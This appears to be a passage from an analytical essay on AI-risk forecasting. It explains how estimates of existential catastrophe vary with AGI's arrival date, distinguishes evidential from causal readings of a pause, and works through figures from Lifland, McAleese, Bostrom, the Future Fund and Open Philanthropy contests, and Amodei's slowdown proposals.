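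He also gives two replies. If AGI comes late because hardware improves slowly, there is no surplus. And if the first superintelligence is safe, it could probably prevent later developers from causing a catastrophe, so the number of groups that could eventually build one matters less than who builds the first.

Surplus hardware could also make takeoff faster, leaving less time between AGI and superintelligence. Bostrom warns that if hardware and algorithms keep improving during a pause in AI development, the advances afterward could be explosive and riskier than steady progress. Lifland, by contrast, thinks takeoff will be faster if AI automates coding early. Both effects could be real, and nobody has established which is larger.

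The political setting could also get worse, as Lifland worried. McAleese adds that a war between major powers, or conflict over resources as the climate changes, could intensify competition over AI. But relations could also improve, and a later arrival would leave more time for warning shots. These possibilities make the risk from late arrivals more uncertain, but they give little reason to expect it to be higher on average.

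A separate argument for earlier arrival is that safe superintelligence could protect people from other dangers. Using Ord's estimates, McAleese put the risk this century from engineered pandemics and other future technologies at about 8%. That risk matters for deciding whether to delay AGI, but it affects the arrival distribution rather than p(t).

Overall, the case that risk falls the later AGI arrives seems stronger, since research and experience accumulate in most futures, whereas surplus hardware and hostile politics depend on why AGI comes late. But this is little guide to how steep the decline is, and all four models rest on guesses or illustrative values, so a forecaster should try several slopes, including zero. These curves also may not describe what would happen if people deliberately delayed AGI.

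### How much do timelines matter?

If a forecaster moves some probability from one arrival date to another, the overall risk changes by the amount moved multiplied by the difference in risk between the two dates. Moving 20% of the probability from a date with a 10% risk to a date with a 40% risk adds 0.20 × 30 = 6 percentage points to the overall risk. A change in timelines therefore has a large effect on the overall risk only if it moves probability between dates whose risks are far apart.

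Under Lifland's nearly flat curve, even a large change has a small effect. Suppose someone keeps his 2022 risks but gives a 30% chance of AGI by 2030, 35% for 2030–2040, 15% for 2040–2060 and 20% for later. The overall risk is

0.30 × 60% + 0.35 × 55% + 0.15 × 50% + 0.20 × 45% = 53.75%

The chance that AGI will arrive by 2030 has risen from 9% to 30%, but the overall risk has risen only from about 50% to about 54%. Even if AGI were certain to arrive between 2025 and 2030, the risk would be only 60%. Someone who strongly disagrees with Lifland's 50% must therefore disagree with him about how dangerous AGI is, or about whether it will arrive at all.

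McAleese's straight line is more sensitive. As long as every possible arrival date is before 2072, the overall risk is 50% minus one percentage point for each year between 2022 and the mean arrival date. A mean of 2050 gives 22% and a mean of 2035 gives 37%, no matter how the probability is spread around the mean.

The next table applies both sets of weights to all five curves. The four models' curves all start in 2022 and use 2028, 2035, 2050 and 2080 to represent the arrival ranges. The original weights are 9%, 28%, 25% and 38%.

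| Risk curve | Overall risk, original weights | Overall risk, shorter timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland's 2022 risks | 50% | 54% |
| Straight line | 20% | 29% |
| Constant proportion, 10% per year | 7% | 13% |
| S-shaped | 26% | 45% |
| Race | 62% | 80% |

Under the constant-proportion curve, shorter timelines add only about 6 percentage points to the risk, but that nearly doubles it. Under the S-shaped curve they add 19 points, because much of the arrival probability moves from dates after the steep part of the curve to dates before it.

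Under the race curve, the risk is 100% in both 2028 and 2035, so moving probability between these dates doesn't change the overall risk. The increase comes almost entirely from putting less probability on 2080, when people would almost certainly have finished the plan. Two forecasters who expect AGI in 2030 and 2040 could therefore get the same overall risk.

TsviBT's own figures use a different arrival distribution, in which AGI has the same chance of arriving in each coming year if it hasn't arrived already. If the intelligence-increasing method becomes available in 10 years, the model gives an overall risk of about 92% with a 5% annual chance of AGI and about 78% with a 3% chance. Having the method in 10 years instead of 15 lowers the risk by 1.8 percentage points with a 5% annual chance and by 3.1 points with a 3% chance. The benefit is smaller with shorter timelines because AGI is likely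 to arrive before the plan is finished whether the method takes 10 years or 15.

### Why can't a single date replace the distribution?

Looking up the risk for the mean or median arrival date is quicker than averaging the risk over all possible dates, but it can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% per year, and AGI is equally likely to arrive in 5 years or in 35 years. The risk is 29.5% for the early date and 1.3% for the late one, so the overall risk is about 15%. The mean arrival date is 20 years away, and the risk for that date is only about 6%.

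The error arises because the curve is convex, falling steeply at first and then flattening out. Arrival 15 years before the mean date raises the risk by 23.4 percentage points, but arrival 15 years after it lowers the risk by only 4.8. These changes don't cancel out, so the average risk is higher than the risk at the mean date. This is an example of Jensen's inequality, the general result that the average of a convex function is at least as large as its value at the average input.

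The size of the error depends on how uncertain the arrival date is and how sharply the risk curve bends. If AGI were equally likely to arrive in 15 or 25 years, the mean would still be 20 years and the overall risk would be 6.9%, close to the 6.1% for arrival at the mean date. With the original dates of 5 and 35 years but a risk that falls by only 1% per year, the overall risk would be 41.4%, compared with 40.9% at the mean date.

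The median has the same problem. Suppose two forecasters accept the curve that falls by 10% per year, and both their forecasts have a mean and median of 20 years. The first gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 5 years, an 80% chance in 20 years and a 10% chance in 35 years. The second gives 40%, 20% and 40% for the same dates. They calculate overall risks of 7.9% and 13.5%.

If the risk changes linearly with the arrival date, the risk at the mean date equals the overall risk. But McAleese's line flattens when it reaches zero, which makes it convex there, so the risk at the mean date can be lower than the overall risk. For example, if AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2032 or 2112, the mean date is 2072, when the line reaches zero. The overall risk is 20%, the average of 40% in 2032 and zero in 2112.

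Where the curve starts flat and then steepens, using a single date overstates the risk instead. In the race model, suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in 10 years or 50 years. The risk is 100% at 10 years and 7% at 50, so the overall risk is about 53%. At the mean of 30 years, the risk is 97%. A forecaster who used the mean would miss the large chance that AGI arrives after the plan is finished.

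Some writers would replace the median with an earlier date. *AGI x-risk timelines*, a 2022 forum post, argues that people should be prepared for AGI by the date when it has a 10% chance of having arrived. The updated version, *AI risk timelines*, borrows a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell to argue that a 10% chance of aliens landing this year would prompt far more action than AI has so far.

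This is reasonable advice about preparation if early arrivals are much more dangerous. For the first of the two forecasters above, the 10% chance of arrival in 5 years contributes 3.0 of the 7.9 percentage points of overall risk. But the 10% date can't replace the distribution in the calculation either, because the risk for arrival in 5 years is 29.5%, almost four times this forecaster's overall risk.

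## Is the risk given a later arrival the same as the risk after a delay?

Suppose a forecaster's risk curve falls from 40% for arrival in 2030 to 20% for arrival in 2045. The 20% is the chance of catastrophe if AGI turns out to arrive in 2045, for whatever reason. Someone considering a pause needs a different number, the chance of catastrophe if AGI would have arrived in 2030 but people held it back until 2045. The curve therefore doesn't show that postponing AGI by 15 years would halve the risk.

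On the evidential reading of a risk curve, the arrival date is evidence about the world. If AGI arrives only in 2045, it was probably hard to build, or a war or a law held it up, and each of these affects how dangerous it is. On the causal reading, somebody changes the date, and what was already true about the technology stays true. If AGI was easy to build before a pause, it will still be easy afterward.

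The same distinction applies to hospital stays. Patients who stay for a month are more likely to die than patients who stay for a day, mainly because they are sicker. Keeping a healthy patient in the hospital for a month would not raise that patient's risk nearly as much.

The formula for the overall risk requires the evidential reading, because it averages over the dates when AGI might arrive. Some practical decisions require it too. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares how much good a given strategy would do in short-timeline and long-timeline scenarios. A funder making that comparison is preparing for an arrival date, not choosing one, and needs to know what else is likely to be true if AGI comes early or late. A government deciding whether to pause AI development needs the causal reading instead.

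### A reply from a forecaster with short timelines

A reply to Lifland's 2022 forecast (posted as elifland) shows why the evidential reading is hard to apply. Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, almost certainly wrote the reply. A year earlier, he had put the chance of AGI before 2030 at about 50%, and his timelines had since shortened by a few years. Lifland put the same chance at 9%.

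Kokotajlo was surprised by how high his own risk estimates were for AGI arriving in 2040–2060 and after 2060. He had previously said that humanity would probably be fine if researchers with longer timelines, such as Cotra, were right, and he still thought so. With Cotra's timelines, he would have put the overall risk below 50%. But AGI could arrive in 2042 without Cotra being right about AI. His estimate for that date covered both worlds where she was basically right and "weird" worlds, such as one where a frightening AI accident in 2025 leads to a ban that works for 15 years, until North Korea builds AGI. He thought the weird worlds were more dangerous than the one Cotra expected because AI would be cheaper to build, there would be more surplus hardware, and takeoff would be faster.

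To see how his two statements fit together, suppose, with invented numbers, that he thinks an AGI arrival in 2042 would mean a 40% chance that Cotra was right and a 60% chance that something unusual delayed it. If the risk is 35% in the first case and 70% in the second, his overall risk estimate for a 2042 arrival is 0.40 × 35% + 0.60 × 70% = 56%. Cotra might agree with both conditional estimates and still give an overall figure close to 35%, because she doesn't need an unusual event to explain AGI arriving in 2042.

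The ban in Kokotajlo's example is a deliberate pause. Hardware could get cheaper during any long pause that doesn't restrict chip production. But North Korea building AGI first depends on how that particular ban fails, so the high risk in his example does not apply to every pause.

He was fairly confident that AGI arriving soon would be very dangerous, but "very unconfident" about the risk from a later arrival. For someone with short timelines, this uncertainty has little effect on the overall risk. If he gives only a 10% chance to arrival after 2040, an error of 20 percentage points in the risk for those dates changes the total by 2 points. The same error changes the total much more if a forecaster with long timelines uses his figures.

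### Two worlds and two forecasters

Suppose there are only two ways the world could be. In the fast world, AGI takes relatively little computing power and research, so it probably arrives early and improves quickly once it exists. In the slow world, it takes much more of both. Two forecasters agree on this description of each world:

| | Fast world | Slow world |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AGI arrives in the 2030s | 70% | 20% |
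| Chance that AGI arrives in the 2040s | 10% | 40% |
| Risk of catastrophe, whatever the arrival date | 60% | 30% |

They disagree only about which world they live in. Anna gives the fast world a 90% chance, and Ben gives it 20%.

For Anna, the probability that the world is fast and AGI arrives in the 2040s is 0.90 × 10% = 9%. The probability that the world is slow and AGI arrives then is 0.10 × 40% = 4%. An arrival in the 2040s would therefore lower her confidence in the fast world from 90% to 9/13, or about 69%. Her risk for the 2040s is

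(9% × 60% + 4% × 30%) / 13% ≈ 51%

Ben's corresponding probabilities are 2% and 32%, so his risk for the 2040s is

(2% × 60% + 32% × 30%) / 34% ≈ 32%

Anna's and Ben's estimates for the same decade differ by 19 percentage points, although they agree completely about how dangerous AGI is in each world. For the 2030s, the same calculation gives 59% for Anna and 44% for Ben.

### Can one forecaster use another's curve?

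Anna might combine Ben's risk curve with her own arrival distribution, which gives AGI a 65% chance of arriving in the 2030s and a 13% chance of arriving in the 2040s. Arrivals in these two decades would then contribute 0.65 × 44% + 0.13 × 32% ≈ 33% to her overall risk, compared with 45% under her own beliefs and 24% under Ben's. Using Ben's curve therefore accounts for only about 9 of the 21 points between them, because it reflects Anna's earlier timeline but not that she considers AGI more dangerous than Ben does for any given arrival date.

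Two people can reweight a shared risk curve by their own probabilities for AGI's arrival date if the reason they disagree about dates has no bearing on the danger. For example, they might disagree about how soon a new chip factory will open and think that the opening date affects only when AGI arrives. But if they disagree about how much research AGI requires, and this also determines how fast it will improve, they need to share risk estimates for each possible amount of research and weight those estimates by their own probabilities.

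The same problem can arise when one person's timelines change. Combining today's shorter timelines with Lifland's 2022 risk estimates assumes that whatever changed the arrival dates did not change the risk for each date. If rapid progress in AI coding is also evidence of a fast takeoff, the old estimates may be too low. Keeping them is easier to justify if timelines became shorter only because companies spent more on chips than expected.

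A curve that combines many people's forecasts is even harder to interpret. Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022) later showed a risk of 50% for arrival in 2025–2029, 28% for the 2030s, 16% for 2040–2059 and 15% for 2060–2099. These figures appear to be its users' combined forecasts. Users may have imagined different reasons for a late arrival, such as steady progress or a ban, depending on when they expected AGI.

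### Why the slope doesn't measure the benefit of a pause

Ben puts the risk at 44% if AGI arrives in the 2030s and 32% if it arrives in the 2040s, but he thinks a pause would not reduce it. Suppose AGI is about to arrive in the 2030s and governments delay it for ten years. Because AGI was about to arrive that early, Ben has already raised his probability of the fast world from 20% to about 47%. The delay doesn't change which world he is in, and the risk in each world is the same for every date, so his estimate stays at 44%.

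In general, let w be a possible world, P(w | t) its probability given that AGI arrives at date t, and r(w, t) the risk in that world for that date. The risk curve is

p(t) = Σ P(w | t) r(w, t)

where Σ means adding up over all the worlds. If AGI would have arrived at date s and a pause moves it to t, the risk becomes

d(s, t) = Σ P(w | s) r(w, t)

The worlds keep the probabilities they had given arrival at s, because the pause provides no evidence about how hard AGI was to build. The slope of the curve mixes two changes:

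p(t) − p(s) = [d(s, t) − p(s)] + [p(t) − d(s, t)]

The first bracket is the effect of the pause, and the second is the effect of learning something from the date. For Ben, the first is zero and the second is −12 percentage points. The formula assumes that the pause changes only the date. If the pause also drives AI development into secret laboratories, for example, r(w, t) must be the risk under those conditions.

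The error can also go the other way, and a flat curve can hide a large benefit from delay. Suppose governments are equally likely to be cooperative or hostile. In the cooperative world, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in the 2030s and a 10% chance of arriving in the 2040s, and ten more years of safety work would reduce the risk from 50% to 30%. In the hostile world, a war cuts off the supply of chips, so the two chances are reversed, and ten more years of safety work would reduce the risk from 80% to 60%. The curve shows a 55% risk for both decades, because late arrivals come mostly from the hostile world. A ten-year pause that left relations between governments unchanged would still lower the risk by 20 percentage points in either world.

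### Models in which people choose the date

McAleese complained in 2022 that most earlier research treated the arrival of superintelligence as a fixed moment to predict, and he asked instead which date would be best. His straight line therefore represents a causal claim that each year of delay lowers the risk by one percentage point.

He compared this gain with other existential risks that build up while humanity waits. Natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add only about 0.0001 percentage points per year, so they are no reason to hurry. In his model, a delay reduces total risk if all other risks together add less than about one percentage point per year.

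This rule gives the wrong answer when the slope comes from evidence. Ben's curve falls by 12 points in a decade, slightly more than McAleese's line. Waiting doesn't lower the AI risk in either of Ben's worlds, so he should accept no other risk in exchange for delay. Under the rule, he would accept up to 1.2 points of other risk for each year of delay.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom also treats the launch date as a choice, but he looks for the date that gives people alive today the longest expected lives. If the initial risk is 50% and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best delay in his model is 9.4 years. If safety work removes only 1% per year, the best choice is to launch as soon as possible. A forecaster's risk estimate might fall by 10% for each year that arrival is later, mostly because late arrival is evidence of a safer world. If the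 forecaster used that 10% as the model's rate of safety progress, they could wait almost a decade and reduce the risk very little.

Using these causal curves to calculate an overall risk can be a mistake too. McAleese's line gives a 22% risk for arrival in 2050, after 28 years of research. If AGI arrives in 2050 because a war stopped AI development and alignment research for ten years, there have been only 18 years of research, and the risk at the same rate of progress is 32%. A forecaster who thinks such interruptions are a likely reason for late arrival should raise the later part of the line before averaging the risk over arrival dates.

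### Amodei's "extra year or two"

The difference between the two readings affects a current policy argument. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. He wrote that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers use the time to advance alignment.

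Published risk curves can't test this claim because they compare worlds where AGI arrives at different times for any number of reasons, while Amodei is describing one particular delay and what people would do during it. Between the midpoints of 2025–2030 and 2030–2040, Lifland's 2022 curve falls by an average of about 1 percentage point every two years, and the Metaculus curve falls by about 6. Both figures may seem small for a great reduction, but neither estimates the effect of the delay Amodei describes.

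His argument also depends on when the extra time comes. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people in significant ways. Studying them to understand dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. He argues that today's models can teach researchers a great deal about how alignment succeeds and fails. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) and more testing among his proposed uses for the time. A curve that plots risk against arrival date alone does not distinguish a year gained in 2023 from a year gained in 2026.

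According to The Indian Express, Amodei also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. If China did overtake them, AGI would come later but from a different developer, and the extra research could help more or less than he expects. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because people's choices change the risk. This is a good reason not to treat p(t) as a property of the date alone, but it doesn't show how much an extra year or two would help.

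Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. He doesn't think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. This is compatible with Amodei's September claim, since a fall from 40% to 20% would be a great reduction but still leave a large risk. Lifland mainly objects to the suggestion that the United States could make the risk very small mostly by itself. The US lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown he thinks necessary, so he expects the slowdown would require an international agreement.

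A policy may also delay AI by much less than the length of the pause it imposes. Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers can use a much more capable new model to improve future models. Lifland's group estimated that applying this to every new model from January 2027 would postpone the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. One estimate is that delaying a single large training run by six weeks while other research continued would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days, though Lifland thought this slightly too low. These are medians of very uncertain distributions, but all are well under a year. Estimating a policy's benefit therefore requires estimating both how long it would delay AI and how much that delay would reduce the risk.

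### When do the two readings agree?

The two readings give the same answer if nothing else affects both the arrival date and the risk, and the pause has no side effects of its own. The date then gives us no further information about the danger, so P(w | t) is the same as P(w | s) for every world that matters to the risk, and the second bracket in the formula is zero.

The condition is unlikely to hold for arrival dates decades apart. The difficulty of building AGI probably affects both when it arrives and how fast takeoff is. Wars and regulation can delay AGI and also change who builds it and how carefully. Some of these factors make late arrivals safer and others make them more dangerous, so they could cancel out, but there is no particular reason to expect that.

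Comparing dates only a year or two apart doesn't solve the problem. Learning that AI will arrive in 2036 instead of 2034 tells a forecaster little about the world, but two years of safety work may also change the risk only a little. Ben's curve falls by an average of 1.2 percentage points per year purely because of what a forecaster learns from the date, while McAleese expects a year of research to remove about 1 point. Over any interval, learning the date could change the risk estimate as much as the safety work whose benefit the forecaster is trying to measure.

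The two readings get closer if a forecaster draws a separate curve for each kind of world. Ben would draw two flat lines, at 60% and 30%, and see that waiting has no benefit in either world. Real worlds differ in more ways than Ben's two do, so some factors will still affect both date and risk within each curve. Separating worlds by how hard AGI is to build and by whether a war or ban delays it would at least deal with the causes that Kokotajlo and Lifland identified.

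## What does a probability "given AGI by 2070" mean?

A probability of catastrophe given AGI by 2070 is an average of the probabilities for each arrival date up to 2070, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each date is. Two people can agree on how dangerous AGI would be at every date and still give different averages if one expects it in the 2030s and the other in the 2060s.

If D is the latest arrival date that counts, the date-bounded conditional is

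q(D) = [∫ f(t) p(t) dt] / F(D)

where the integral runs from the present to D. The integral is the probability that AGI arrives by D and causes an existential catastrophe. Dividing by F(D) gives the risk on the assumption that AGI does arrive in time.

Dividing by F(D) removes the forecaster's overall chance of arrival by D, but q(D) still depends on how they spread that chance over the years. If a forecaster halves f(t) for every date before 2070, the integral and F(2070) both halve, so q(2070) stays the same. If the forecaster instead moves some probability from 2060 to 2035, F(2070) stays the same, but q(2070) changes unless AGI would be equally dangerous at both dates.

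### Calculating q(D) from Lifland's forecast

The rows of Lifland's 2022 forecast give q(D) for each date at which a row ends:

| Condition | Chance of arrival, F(D) | Arrival by D and catastrophe | q(D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2025 | 1% | 0.65% | 65% |
| AGI by 2030 | 9% | 5.45% | 61% |
| AGI by 2040 | 37% | 20.85% | 56% |
| AGI by 2060 | 62% | 33.35% | 54% |
| No bound | 100% | 50.45% | 50% |

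The year 2070 falls in his last row, which covers everything after 2060. If a quarter of that row's 38% belongs to the 2060s, q(2070) is 37.6% / 71.5%, or about 53%. Any other split would give a figure between 50% and 54%.

These averages fall more slowly than the risk curve, because the early, more dangerous dates stay in the average as D moves later. Lifland's risk for arrival between 2040 and 2060 is 50%, but his q(2060) is 54%. A reader who took the 54% as the danger of AGI arriving in 2060 would overstate it. The speed at which the average moves is

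q′(D) = [f(D) / F(D)] × [p(D) − q(D)]

Suppose q(2070) is 15%, the risk for arrival in 2070 is 5%, F(2070) is 60% and f(2070) is 1% per year. Moving the bound one year later then lowers q by only about 0.17 percentage points, which is 1/60 of the 10-point gap between q(2070) and the risk for arrival in 2070.

### Recovering the risk between two dates

Two date-bounded conditionals from the same forecaster, together with the chances of arrival by each date, give the average risk for arrivals between the dates. For an earlier date C and a later date D, it is

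[F(D) q(D) − F(C) q(C)] / [F(D) − F(C)]

With Lifland's figures for 2040 and 2060, this is (33.35% − 20.85%) / 25% = 50%, the risk he gave for that row. The rounded values of 56% and 54% give 51% instead.

Rounding causes larger errors when the dates are close together. Suppose a forecaster reports 16% given AGI by 2060 and 15% given AGI by 2070, with arrival chances of 55% and 60%. The formula gives a 4% average risk for the 2060s. But if the forecaster rounded both risks to the nearest percentage point, the true average could be between zero and 15.5%.

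The formula can also expose inconsistent answers. If someone reports a 40% chance of catastrophe given AGI by 2040 and 15% given AGI by 2070, with arrival chances of 30% and 60%, their answers imply a 12% probability of arrival by 2040 followed by catastrophe, but only 9% for arrival by 2070 followed by catastrophe. This is impossible, because every arrival by 2040 is also an arrival by 2070. The formula gives an average risk of −10% for arrivals between the two dates.

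### Multiplying one person's risk by another's chance of arrival

Suppose Clara and Dan agree that the risk is 60% if AGI arrives before 2035 and 20% if it arrives between 2035 and 2070. Clara puts three quarters of her pre-2070 probability before 2035, so her q(2070) is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. Dan puts a quarter of his there, so his q(2070) is 30%.

Dan gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2070. If he multiplies this by Clara's 50% probability of catastrophe given AGI by 2070, he gets a 30% probability that AGI arrives by 2070 and causes a catastrophe. But his own probability of catastrophe given AGI by 2070 is 30%, so his own figures give 0.60 × 30% = 18%. The mistake is easy to miss because both numbers refer to AGI by 2070 and the multiplication rule is correct, but the rule only works if both probabilities come from the same set of beliefs.

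Dan could safely use Clara's separate risks for the two periods if their disagreement about dates has no bearing on how dangerous AGI is. His chances of arrival are 15% before 2035 and 45% from then to 2070, so his total risk is 0.15 × 60% + 0.45 × 20% = 18%.

How large the error can be depends on the risk curve. A forecaster's q(D) lies between the lowest and highest risks on their curve before D. Under the curve that Clara and Dan share, a borrowed q(2070) could be wrong by up to 40 percentage points, whereas Lifland's risks span only 20 points in total. There is no error if the risk is the same for every date, or if both people spread their pre-2070 probability the same way.

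### The Future Fund's 15%

The Future Fund's 15% comes from a 2022 prize competition. The fund offered $500,000 to anyone whose analysis moved one of its probabilities to a stated threshold, and up to $1.5 million for larger changes. Beckstead and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, listed these positions:

| Proposition | Position | Thresholds for $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
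| Existential catastrophe from loss of control of AGI, given AGI by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% |
| AGI by January 1, 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% |
| AGI by January 1, 2100 | 60% | 30% |

The probabilities were Nick Beckstead's own, not necessarily those of the rest of the fund's team. AGI meant AI as transformative as programs that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less. An AI-caused extinction would also count as the arrival of AGI, even if no economic transformation came first, so the definition rules out the case in which a weaker AI destroys humanity and AGI never arrives.

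The table doesn't give the probability of AGI by 2070, which we need to multiply by the 15%. It must lie between the 20% for 2043 and the 60% for 2100. The probability that AGI arrives by 2070 and causes a catastrophe is therefore between 3% (0.20 × 15%) and 9% (0.60 × 15%).

Narrowing this range requires an assumption about the years in between. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, assumed that the chance of arrival by a given year rises in a straight line from 2043 to 2100, which puts it at 39% by 2070 and gives a result of 5.8%. Beckstead's description of his beliefs gives a similar result. He pictured a probability density that declines steadily to about half its starting height by 2100, with a long tail afterward. A density of this shape that adds up to 60% by 2100 gives about 41% by 2070, and so a result of about 6.2%. It also gives almost exactly 20% by 2043,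 which matches his table.

The risk given AGI by 2043 could be anything from zero, if all the danger came from later arrivals, to 31%, if early arrivals accounted for the whole 6.2%.

The prize rules treated the three propositions as separate targets, although an argument about dates could also change the 15%. Suppose Beckstead thought the average risk was 25% if AGI arrived before 2043 and 6% if it arrived between 2043 and 2070, which gives about 15% with his arrival chances. An essay that persuaded him to give AGI an 80% chance by 2043 and 90% by 2070 would raise his answer to 23%, even if it never discussed alignment. Habryka, who commented on the announcement, wrote that he was stuck because he didn't know what Beckstead's main points of disagreement were. He could not have worked out from the 15% alone whether to argue about danger or about dates.

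### The Open Philanthropy contest

The Future Fund's team resigned in November 2022, when its funder, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, collapsed. Beckstead directed entrants to a smaller contest run by Open Philanthropy, which kept the 2043 and 2070 dates (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Open Philanthropy defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less, but it also welcomed essays about related concepts such as transformative AI.

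Each essay had to address either timelines or risk, not both. This kept essays focused, but anyone answering the risk question still had to assume some distribution of arrival dates before 2070. Two entrants could give different answers because they assumed different distributions, which neither had to defend.

The judges were Open Philanthropy employees whose probabilities ranged from about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043 and from about 5% to 50% for an existential catastrophe given AGI by 2070. Different timelines could explain some of the range in the catastrophe probabilities. Suppose every judge put the risk at 50% if AGI arrived before 2043 and 10% if it arrived from then to 2070. A judge who gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2043 and 40% by 2070 would put the risk given AGI by 2070 at 20%. A judge who gave it 45% and 65% would put that risk at 38%. Even with risk this dependent on the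 arrival date, the 18-point difference is less than half of the 45-point range, so the judges probably also disagreed about how dangerous AGI would be at a given date.

One entry, *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* (2023), gave an answer of about 6%. Metaculus users had forecast a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% within a five-year period by 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would be the cause if such a catastrophe occurred. The entry multiplied these to get 17%, then divided by Cotra's 65% chance of AGI by 2070 to get a 26% risk of an AI catastrophe given AGI by 2070. Its own model of possible scenarios implied that 22% of these catastrophes would be both permanent and due to loss of control, which gave 5.7%.

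The division by 65% has the same fault as Dan's multiplication. The 17% reflects the timelines of Metaculus users, so the divisor should be those users' probability of AGI by 2070 instead of Cotra's. The final answer would be 4.7% if that probability were 80%, and 7.5% if it were 50%.

The 17% also covers a different set of catastrophes from the contest question. It includes those caused by AGI that arrives between 2070 and 2100, or by AI that falls short of AGI, and removing them would lower the answer. It excludes catastrophes after 2100, and adding those would raise it. The writers acknowledged that they had no time to model this step properly and that a different starting figure would change all their estimates by the same factor. The answer to the contest question therefore depends on the 26%, but their main conclusion, that loss of control and other AGI-related dangers carry similar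 existential risks, does not.

They also reported that their total for all AGI-related existential catastrophes, 11.7%, agreed well with 12% from Metaculus. But the 12% isn't conditional on AGI by 2070, and both figures start from the same 17%. Metaculus users thought 68% of AI catastrophes would kill at least 95% of people, which gives 17% × 68% = 12%. The entry multiplied 17% by 45%, for the permanent share, and then divided by 65%, which together is almost the same as multiplying by 69%, so the agreement is mostly a coincidence.

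Open Philanthropy received 135 submissions to the contest, and this one did not win. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) cautioned that the judges did not endorse every conclusion in the six winning essays and that another panel might reasonably have chosen different winners.

### The deadline for the catastrophe

The contest question sets no deadline for the catastrophe. Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a report on its 2022 forecasting tournament, and a survey of the participants shows how much a deadline can matter. As Hadshar reports, the institute asked for the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 and by 2200, in both cases given AGI by 2070:

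| Median answer | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100, no condition | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

If each median were one person's view, the superforecasters would place two thirds of the extinction risk through 2200 after 2100, at least 30 years after AGI arrives. The experts would place only a seventh of it that late. The experts' estimate of the risk is six times the superforecasters' by 2100 but little more than twice as high by 2200, so part of the disagreement is about how soon extinction would follow AGI.

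However, one person is unlikely to hold all these median views. A 0.225% risk by 2100 and a 1% risk given AGI by 2070 imply at most a 22.5% chance of AGI by 2070. If the chance were higher, the risk from those arrivals alone would exceed 0.225%. Yet *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the tournament's superforecasters gave a 21% chance of AGI by 2050, based on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that it exists. That leaves at most 1.5 percentage points for the next 20 years. The survey included only some of the tournament's participants, and it defined extinction slightly differently when it added the condition, so the mismatch may come from how the institute collected the answers.

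A different group of superforecasters estimated the probability of AGI's arrival, which the Future Fund's table did not include. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports that forecasters working with the company Good Judgment gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070. If it does arrive by then, they put the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6%. Multiplying the two medians gives about a 2.4% chance that both events happen. The 6% is double the tournament's 3% for the same two dates, but an existential catastrophe includes outcomes in which people survive.

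Confusing the two deadlines can also make figures that measure different things look comparable. In a table of AI risk estimates, Hadshar lists the 5.8% derived from Beckstead's numbers under the year 2070, next to Carlsmith's 5%. Carlsmith's figure is for a catastrophe by 2070, while Beckstead's is for a catastrophe following AGI that arrives by 2070, which could come much later. If the risk is 15% for every arrival date and the lag between AGI and catastrophe is exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 years, only about 4.8 of the 5.8 percentage points come from catastrophes before 2070.

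### Arrivals after 2070

Multiplying q(D) by F(D) leaves out AGI that arrives after D. The overall risk is

R = F(D) q(D) + ∫ f(t) p(t) dt

where the integral now runs from D onward. Someone who knew only Lifland's 54% given AGI by 2060 and his 62% chance of arrival by then would have missed the 17 percentage points from later arrivals, a third of his overall risk.

Beckstead's numbers imply a probability of about 19% that AGI arrives between 2070 and 2100, and 40% that it arrives later or never. If the risk from AGI arriving after 2070 were 5%, his total would rise from 6.2% to between 7% and 9%, depending on how much of the 40% is the probability that AGI never arrives. If the risk were 15%, the same as for earlier arrivals, the total would be between 9% and 15%.

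In 2022, 2070 fell near the middle of many people's probability distributions for AGI's arrival. By 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave AGI about a 63% chance of arriving by 2070 (interpolating linearly between the panel's dates), compared with Beckstead's 41%. Both put about 63% of that pre-2070 probability before 2050. If the average risks before and after 2050 were unchanged, Beckstead's 15% probability of catastrophe given AGI by 2070 would still be about right for the panel's dates, and only the chance of arrival would need updating. Multiplying the two probabilities would then give about 9% instead of about 6%. The comparison is rough, because the panel's definition of AGI leaves out physical work and the two distributions may differ within each period.

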